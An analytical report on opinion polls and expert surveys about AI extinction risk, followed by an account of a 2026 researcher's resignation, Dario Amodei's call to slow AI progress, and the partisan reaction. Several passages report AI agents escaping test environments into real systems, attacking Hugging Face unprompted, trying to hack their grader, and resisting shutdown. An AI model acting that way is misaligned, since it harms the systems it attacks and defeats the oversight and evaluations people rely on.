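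The best evidence on longer exposure comes from repeated surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked different samples of Americans to name possible causes of human extinction. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and later to 24%, though its author calls the method rough. The 2026 update, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, tentatively attributes the growth in awareness to faster progress in AI and heavy media attention. Surveys can't separate these two causes, because AI gets into the news when it improves.

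No experiment has reproduced the effect of seeing warnings about AI in a social media feed for months. A feed mixes a clip of Hinton with jokes, chatbot advertisements and a relative's theory about bunkers. It also responds to the user, so a person who watches one frightening video to the end will probably be shown another. Researchers could pay volunteers to follow randomly assigned accounts for three months, then compare their opinions. Even that would miss part of the effect, because the volunteers' friends would see different posts and talk to them about those posts.

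## What opinion surveys find, and how the question changes the answer

Two surveys of Americans in April 2023, eleven days apart, got very different results because they asked different questions about AI and human extinction. The polling firm YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults which threat was most likely to cause human extinction, and an estimated 4% chose AI.

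Other results fall almost everywhere in between, and some are higher. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name threats in their own words, while YouGov (2025) gave Americans a list. A Yahoo/YouGov poll reported 53% in October 2025. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the views of registered voters shortly before summer 2026. That September, while the warnings were in the news, pollsters ran at least three more national surveys. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one commissioned by Politico. The others appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

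| Date | Country and sample | Pollster | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | US, 2,444 adults | Rethink Priorities | Most likely cause of human extinction, one choice | 4% chose AI |
| December 2022 | US and Netherlands, small online samples | Existential Risk Observatory | Name three likely causes of extinction, no list | 7% (US) and 11% (Netherlands) named AI |
| July–August 2024 | Britain, 1,452 adults | Rethink Priorities | Name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, no list | 9% named AI |
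| August 2025 | US, 1,128 adult citizens | YouGov | Choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 16% chose robots or AI |
| May–June 2026 | US, 3,008 registered voters | The Argument | How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| April 2023 | US, 20,810 adults | YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat |
| October 2025 | US | Yahoo/YouGov | AI as a danger to humanity | 53% |
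| September 2026 | US | CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| September 2026 | US, 2,064 adults | Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| September 2026 | US adults | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat |

### How many threats people may choose

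In the American polls, 4% of respondents chose AI when they had one choice, and 16% did when they had up to three. When respondents could select as many threats as they liked, 46% were concerned about AI. Someone who thinks nuclear war is most likely to end humanity, and AI second most likely, counts as worried about AI if the pollster allows three choices but not if it allows one.

Questions that let people express concern about any number of threats pick up a lot of weak concern, however. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about nine threats one at a time. 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one person in ten was concerned about all nine threats. Only 2% chose aliens from the list in August 2025. The 25% figure is a rough baseline for how many people will express concern about nearly anything a pollster mentions.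 Concern about AI, at 46%, is well above that baseline, but it is less impressive compared with 25% than with zero.

AI's rank among the threats moves around less than its percentage. In the 2023 poll about two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) came next, then AI, in fifth place. On the 2025 list, AI was fifth again:

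- nuclear war, 55%
- climate change, 34%
- a pandemic, 26%
- a meteor or asteroid, 22%
- robots or AI, 16%
- a volcano or tsunami, 15%
- a religious apocalypse, 12%

YouGov put a similar list to the British public in 2023, and the results were 55% for nuclear war, 38% for climate change, 29% for pandemics, 20% for a meteor and 17% for AI. The two countries' answers were very similar. The Center for AI Safety's statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the public in both countries rated it closer to a meteor.

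AI ranks lower when people judge how likely each threat is. In the second 2023 poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, which put it seventh of the nine threats, ahead of only mass infertility and aliens.

### When nobody mentions AI

To avoid suggesting AI as an answer, Rethink Priorities gave people in Britain three blank spaces instead of a list and asked what was most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the replies into categories, people checked its work, and the researchers weighted the results to match the adult population. Climate change was the most common answer, named by 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). AI came just behind natural disasters, at 9%.

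In 2023, 17% of people given YouGov's British list chose AI, so removing the list seems to have roughly halved the figure. The real effect of prompting was probably larger, because people filling in the blanks nearly always gave three answers, while people using the list chose about two on average. Most threats should therefore have been named more often without the list. Climate change, pandemics and cosmic events were, by a quarter to a half. If AI had risen in the same proportion, between 21% and 26% of people would have named it.

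Nuclear war is harder to compare because many people simply wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. Overall, 75% mentioned some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction.

The earlier American and Dutch surveys also let people write in their own answers, and 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, compared with 9% in Britain. The samples and dates differ too much to say that the Dutch worry more than the British, but in all three countries about one person in ten thought of AI without being prompted.

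That is no longer true in the United States, where the Existential Risk Observatory's rough measure had reached 34% by 2026. No other measure shows such a large change. Given this change, the British figure from 2024 is a poor guide to what Americans, and perhaps the British, would write today.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "could potentially"

Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Someone who holds the median view should say no when asked whether extinction is likely, because they think there's an 85% chance that it won't happen. But they might well call a 15% risk "moderate", and they would very probably say yes if a pollster asked whether they were concerned. The same belief could therefore put someone outside The Argument's 27% but inside Politico's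 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the person thinks the outcome would be terrible or that they think it might happen. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned about it, presumably because some believers expect God to end the world and aren't troubled by that. For AI the two shares were almost the same, with 46% concerned and 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely, so the choice between the two words can't by itself explain the gap between polls. The answer scale and the rest of the question's wording matter too. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with than a statement that AI will end the human race.

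The cut-off that journalists choose can matter as much as the question. In the online Politico poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate, and 22% saw very little risk or none. The first three groups add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%, which is no longer a majority. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) goes further, though people who called the risk moderate are not necessarily terrified.

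Survey figures are much lower when the question sets a deadline. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, an estimated 9% of Americans thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. YouGov's question about the end of the human race has no deadline, so people who expect trouble in 2300 can give the same answer as people who expect it within a year. Most extinction warnings in the news are about the next few years, and the polls with the highest figures don't show how many people expect extinction that soon.

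People's answers aren't always consistent, either. Before naming any threats, YouGov asked respondents how concerned they were about the human race ending from any cause, and 43% were concerned. A few questions later, 66% of the same respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Logically, anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. Naming a cause makes the danger feel bigger because it gives people something to picture.

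Other changes to the questions made little difference. Critics complained that YouGov's first April 2023 poll had asked about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks" from AI. In the second poll, YouGov moved the "profound risks" question to the end, asked about other threats as well, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned, and 10% thought it impossible. YouGov also randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about pausing AI development for six months. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it gave only the worried technologists' argument, and 60% when it gave arguments from both sides.

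### Who answers

YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys for small rewards. It then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past votes. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. If people who join online panels spend more time reading about AI than other people do, the poll will overstate how many people have an opinion about it.

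Some panel members also click through surveys without reading the questions. In a Pew Research Center test, 12% of people under 30 in an opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers distort results most for rare responses and among young people, so they may have inflated the 3% who expect a zombie apocalypse and perhaps the 17% who are "almost certain" about AI. They could also have exaggerated the age gap in the second 2023 poll, in which 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 or over were concerned about AI ending humanity.

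Opt-in panels can't be the main reason for the high figures, though. Quinnipiac, which has long telephoned randomly chosen numbers, got the highest share in the table. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a randomly recruited panel in June and July 2026, also found more pessimism than optimism, with 39% of Americans expecting AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years and 18% expecting a positive effect. It didn't ask about extinction. Measuring the effect of opt-in panels would require asking both kinds of sample the same extinction question in the same week.

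### Before and after September 2026

These polls are weak evidence of a trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. The figure was 27% in The Argument's poll in early June 2026, 63% in Politico's in mid-September and 73% in Quinnipiac's at the end of that month, which would mean that fear of extinction almost tripled in four months. But in April 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely, and comparing that result with The Argument's would suggest that fear fell sharply over three years.

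Our World in Data points out that research on attitudes to AI has few comparable figures over long periods. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, found mixed evidence even on whether people were becoming more positive or more negative about AI in general. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has repeated its question about the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. It had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the marketing website MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

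Concern fell by about ten points over 20 months in which AI improved rapidly, then recovered most of the loss. The fall is too large to be sampling error, but the rise between March and June 2025 is only slightly larger than the margin of error for comparing two polls of that size. YouGov ran its first poll just after the open letter calling for a pause came out, so the 46% may have been a temporary peak caused by the news. If so, the high figures from September 2026 could fall too.

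Two later results shouldn't be added to the series. Yahoo writes its own questions, so its 53% in October 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that concern rose by ten points over the summer. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't name AI. The 41% can't be treated as an upper limit on concern about AI. Anyone who fears AI should logically also fear "a technology", but the answers about nuclear weapons show that respondents don't reliably follow that logic.

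All three September polls came after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Public First, the firm that ran the Politico survey, began interviewing on 13 September, a day after The New York Times reported on Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Some of the increase was probably real. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found liberals much more concerned than in 2023 and conservatives about as concerned as before, so the national figure must have risen unless moderates became much less concerned. In Politico's poll, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, which is also higher than The Argument's 27%, and those two answers are closer in meaning than the headline figures are.

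People's general opinion of AI hardly changed, however. In September 2026, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, much the same as in March. The warnings may have made people think about extinction without changing their overall view of AI.

### Rogue machines or people with machines

People who fear for human survival can have different threats in mind. Quinnipiac also asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said AI agents acting on their own. So although 73% were concerned about human survival, at most 33% can both have that concern and worry more about autonomous AI. Many of the others may be thinking of terrorists, foreign armies or their own government.

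The question forced respondents to choose, but someone can worry about both dangers, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the public reject the researchers' argument. Researchers also warn about engineered pathogens and other misuse. But a campaigner who quotes the 73% as support for the claim that superintelligence will escape human control overstates how many people hold that view.

Support for stopping AI development also appears to depend on the options offered. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is now "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow development and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some people who choose a pause when given two options evidently want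 something milder.

### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritised AI therefore didn't think it was likely to cause extinction, and presumably cared about jobs, data centers or their children's schools. Rounding affects percentages this small, but politicians would find few voters in this poll who are motivated by the risk of extinction.

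Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That could explain why someone might expect the end of humanity and still vote on the price of groceries. The magazine's discussion compares this with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it.

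The Annenberg surveys provide some evidence for Jain's view. Between early spring and early summer 2026, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, but the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about 40%. Nearly all the same people took part both times.

Some people who say extinction is likely may have first thought about it when the pollster called, and may stop thinking about it when the survey ends. MarketingProfs reported that in late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 72% were not concerned about AI taking their job or reducing their hours, which leaves at most 28% who were. Part of this difference is because retired people have no job to lose, but the result also suggests that people express concern about extinction easily.

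People may also believe the warning but see nothing they can do about it, or expect extinction at some distant date and reasonably care more about the next four years. Limiting people to two issues is also restrictive. When pollsters don't make people choose, the same subject looks like a priority for almost everyone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said it about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. These results don't show which of these goals voters would give up to get another, though a politician could read them as a mandate.

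### Fear of looking silly

Rethink Priorities offered two explanations for why British respondents chose AI from a list more often than they wrote it in. AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on the list reassures them that it's an acceptable answer. The researchers called both explanations speculative.

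The setting doesn't favour the second explanation, embarrassment. People were typing into a web form for strangers they would never meet, so they probably had little reason to fear ridicule. Embarrassment should be stronger when talking to an interviewer by telephone, yet Quinnipiac's telephone poll got the highest share of all. Embarrassment may still play a part, because Quinnipiac's interviewers raised the subject themselves, at a time when the heads of AI companies were talking about it on television. The rise in unprompted answers in the United States fits both explanations, since more news coverage would remind people of the danger and also make it more respectable to mention.

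List experiments are a standard way to measure beliefs that people hide. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees four unrelated statements and reports only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other group does the same with those four plus a fifth, which might be "AI will probably cause human extinction this century". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of people accept the fifth statement. If only 20% accept it when asked directly, about 10% of people are hiding their opinion.

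There appears to be no published list experiment on AI extinction. One would need several thousand participants, because the method gives imprecise estimates. A cheaper study could ask people what they believe and what share of others they think agree with them. If most people greatly underestimated that share, they would have a reason to keep quiet even though their view was common.

In Politico's poll, 26% said that AI executives who warn of extinction are marketing their products, while about half said that they mean it. People can also believe the warnings without admiring those who give them, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

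### What people who know AI think

In YouGov's second 2023 poll, people who used AI more were also more afraid of it, which suggests that the warnings don't appeal only to people who know nothing about AI. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reported a figure of 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 13 points above the average. Age may explain some of this, because young people use AI more and worry more about extinction. People who say they know a great deal about AI also may not.

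However, people who use AI are more optimistic about its overall effects. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Someone can like a chatbot and find it useful but suspect that its successors will be dangerous, as quite a few AI researchers seem to.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of researchers in late 2023, questioning 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The typical researcher thus expected things to turn out well, but thought the risk too high to ignore. The public's median was higher,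 at about 15%, though ordinary people may use "15%" loosely to mean "probably not".

Experts made the same kind of mistake as YouGov's respondents. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median estimate doubled to 10%. A failure of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows that an expert's p(doom) also depends on what the question makes them imagine.

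University College London's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers gives a different impression. It asked about the benefits and risks of AI broadly, and the most widely shared worries were familiar ones such as disinformation and the use of personal data without consent. The survey is compatible with the results from Grace and colleagues, although people who think the extinction warnings are fringe can cite the former and people who think they are mainstream can cite the latter. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of AI-generated disinformation at nearly 100% will name disinformation when asked what worries them. The public polls differ for the same reason.

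Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who enjoy thinking about the far future were probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Having more respondents doesn't solve this problem, so University College London's larger survey isn't necessarily more representative.

It is also unclear whether building AI makes someone an expert on extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions such as elections and wars, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely moved closer together. The specialists knew more about AI, but some had chosen their careers because they already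 feared it. The superforecasters' records did not cover questions like extinction.

Some of the disagreement may come from experts not having heard the argument. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for the argument that machines with almost any goal would resist shutdown. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but many researchers appear never to have studied the extinction argument, whether they dismiss it or accept the risk.

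All these expert surveys took place before the AI advances of 2026 and before some of the field's leading figures began to talk about a takeover within three years, so the median may no longer be 5%.

### Which kinds of "fringe" survive

The belief that AI might cause human extinction is not fringe in the sense of being rare. Even the 9% of British adults who would name AI without prompting are nearly five million people. In every American poll that asked directly about concern, more than a third of respondents said they were concerned.

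The narrower belief that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years is much less common. In 2023 fewer than one American in ten thought extinction was even moderately likely within a decade. The share has probably grown since, but the 17% who answered "almost certain" in Politico's poll didn't give a date. In mid-2026 only about one voter in fifty treated the danger as a political priority. A congressional candidate who campaigned only on that danger would have had fringe priorities, even in a district where most people agreed that the risk was real.

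By 2023, it was common for experts to give extinction a small but serious probability, though only a minority expected it. Opinion polls are badly suited to showing whether people are embarrassed to say what they think about extinction, because asking about it already makes it a normal thing to talk about.

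## The September 2026 warnings and the charge of a hoax

On Tuesday, 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and said that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. By the following Monday, Donald Trump was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. The extinction warning had become a party-political argument, although polls suggest that American opinion was already dividing before Trump commented.

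### What Coxon wrote

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people soften this for the press but admit their fear in private.

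Coxon also tried to explain why people at AI companies keep building the technology. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to build it first. He objected to anyone launching such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI.

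The thread is one insider's testimony, with no documents or names. It also gives no probabilities, so the belief that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Coxon did give up his stock options to write it, leaving two months before he would have received them, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Fewer people than that saw it, since one person can account for several views. By comparison, the same blog puts Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI at 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's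 February 2026 resignation from Anthropic at about 1 million.

Leike and Sharma had also warned about safety, so the message alone probably doesn't explain the difference. paddo credits the replies from Coxon's colleagues, which began within hours. People also had new reasons to pay attention. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

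### The replies from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036, so it doesn't apply to the deadline in Coxon's post, which was the end of the decade.

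Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described this as a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves discover that others share it and start to say so. That would fit Coxon's claim about private fear, and it would mean that the warnings had been embarrassing to express even at companies where many people believed them. However, colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating had good reason to stay quiet, so we can't tell from the replies how common his view was.

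On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

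He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of its competitors.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors can't legally agree on whatever they like.
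3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to paddo, he told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed about the danger, but Coxon was willing to consider a ban, while Amodei meant to keep building.

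Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the slowdown that weekend. A company that asks governments to impose its own rules on competitors also gives an argument to people who suspect regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges in the essay that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before.

### How reporters retold it

News organisations mostly covered the resignation soberly, but small changes in wording made the warning milder or stronger. Coxon had written that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone. In the Associated Press version on MPR News, "some" of the people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life". The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks* attributed the warning that AI could "kill us all" to Coxon himself, as the Issues & Insights editorial had.

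Stanciuc was more careful, pointing out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake, and that Hubinger's 10% was a personal estimate. A quotation also circulated in which Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the thread "outlandish", but paddo couldn't find an original source for it.

Amodei then made the argument on television. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about the risks. Some commentators thought he hadn't gone far enough, including the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. By the time the president called the warnings a hoax, people who had followed the story for a week could have read that they were accurate, overdue or too weak.

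### The "psyop"

The main opposing account came from "All-In", a podcast by four technology investors, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who now co-chairs the president's science council. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. "Psyop", short for psychological operation, is a military term for spreading messages to influence what people think and do. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts spent much of the episode, released three days before Trump's posts, describing an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

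There was some coordination in the publicity. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently spoken to the newspaper in advance, as people who resign with a message often do, and as companies do when they launch products. The coordination is not evidence that he was lying or working for anyone else.

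On 16 September, Sacks went further and suggested that the resignation itself was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Messages showing that somebody asked or paid Coxon to resign would support this. The thread's content counts against the idea that Anthropic was behind it, because Coxon accused the company of irresponsibility and its head of alignment science then admitted that it had no plan, which few companies would choose to say shortly before selling shares.

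The suspected plotters also differ depending on the supposed motive. If the purpose was to influence the election, they would presumably be Democrats or their donors. If it was to suppress open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, they would be companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their own models. A supporter of the theory can switch to one explanation whenever evidence counts against the other.

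### "HOAX" and "SICK conspiracy"

On Monday, 14 September, Trump published a series of posts about AI on Truth Social, his social media platform. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He separately claimed that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said only China was happy about.

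The first accusation is that the warnings are false, and the second is that opposition to AI is organised. The conspiracy Trump alleges would include people who object to a data center near their home because of noise or electricity bills, and who may never have thought about superintelligence. It would presumably also include Amodei, whose company needs data centers.

According to Basu, Trump also accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI, and he grouped fear of AI with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, all of which he calls hoaxes. Most Americans already have a firm opinion about the Russia investigation, and it usually matches their party's, so someone who had never thought about AI takeover could now guess from the comparison which side they were supposed to be on.

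Later that day Huang took a call from Trump on speakerphone, on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Trump told an audience of technology executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". The call connected the president's posts with the podcast hosts' theory, but Trump may not have got the idea from the podcast, since he had long opposed AI regulation and had called many things hoaxes before.

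Trump's position on AI's dangers was less simple than the word "hoax" implies, since his administration evidently thought some models dangerous enough to restrict. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, officials had considered checking the most capable models before release, though Trump weakened the plan when Sacks and industry leaders objected. A person can consistently fear AI-assisted hacking and dismiss the idea of a robot takeover.

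### Which sites repeated which account

Conservative publications began responding before Trump did, and they didn't all agree. On 11 September a user of the forum Free Republic reposted the editorial that called people like Coxon a doomsday cult. The next day The American Conservative reported Amodei's essay under the neutral headline *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial published on the day of Trump's posts, ridiculed Amodei without relying on claims of a plot. It called him the most annoying chief executive in the country, and its full headline includes "Shut Up And Dribble", a phrase that a Fox News host had once aimed at basketball players who talked about politics.

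PJ Media, another conservative site, did suggest one. In *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, Pinsker (2026) asks whether the executives share "a convergence of fears or a convergence of financial interests", and suggests that they want to become a cartel with government protection. He is also suspicious of an announcement by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, that he wouldn't run for president if Kamala Harris did. He treats the extinction warning as one more Democratic-era trick. Pinsker may have taken the word "psyop" from the podcast four days earlier, but it was already common online.

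Someone could reject the warnings for Pinsker's reason or for Trump's, but not consistently for both. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Greed can't explain why executives would ask for rules that would bankrupt their companies, and if the rules would protect a cartel instead, Trump has no reason to be puzzled.

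Some writers on the left rejected the warnings as a distraction but wanted more regulation of AI. A hostile post about Coxon is therefore poor evidence of how its author votes. No published study appears to have counted how often people on forums repeated each account that September, so these examples show which arguments people made but not which were most popular.

### Whether opinion split by party

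The best evidence of a political split comes from a YouGov question about concern that AI will end humanity, asked in both 2023 and 2026. Two other YouGov polls give results by party rather than ideology.

| When | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| 2026, published by 15 September | Same question | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
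| August 2025 | Chose AI from a list of likely causes of extinction, up to three choices | Democrats 12% | Republicans 18% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, though the difference was too small to mean much. By September 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points, mostly because their concern had grown. Conservatives' level of concern hardly changed, and 44% were still concerned about the end of humanity, even though their president calls that view a hoax.

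The two party polls used different questions, which may partly explain why Republicans appeared more worried in 2025 and Democrats much more worried a year later. The 2025 poll allowed only three choices, and Democrats are more likely to use one of theirs on climate change, which leaves fewer for AI. The party samples were also small. If each contained 350 to 400 people, a six-point difference is about the size of the margin of error.

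For *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are, and respondents could have had job losses, deepfakes or electricity bills in mind. The comparison shows that Republicans were much less alarmed than Democrats about AI in general by late September, with independents, at 45%, closer to Democrats. It can't show that the parties swapped places on extinction, because a Democrat who answered "very serious" may not fear extinction at all, and a Republican who didn't choose that answer may still think the risks somewhat serious.

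Liberals and Democrats aren't the same group, since many Democrats call themselves moderate and some moderates vote Republican. Answers to the repeated question are good evidence of a growing division by ideology. They make a similar division by party likely, but don't measure it.

### What Trump's posts could have changed

People who know little about a subject often adopt the position of politicians they trust, which political scientists call following a party cue. Voters may well form their views on AI extinction this way, because the arguments are technical and few voters treat the subject as a priority. Basu reports that people inside AI companies fear that warning about catastrophe will come to look like opposition to Trump.

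The polls can't show that it has happened. YouGov had published its ideology figures by 15 September, one day after Trump's posts, so it must have done most or all of the interviews before he posted. Something else had already made liberals more worried. They may have been reacting to the technology industry's alliance with Trump, visible since 2025. They may also have read more about the summer's hacking incidents, or noticed that AI had improved.

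Conservatives' steady level of concern is just as hard to interpret, because two explanations fit it. Perhaps nothing about AI in those three years made them more worried. Or perhaps AI's progress would have raised their concern as much as it raised liberals', but politicians and commentators they trusted kept telling them that the real danger was losing to China.

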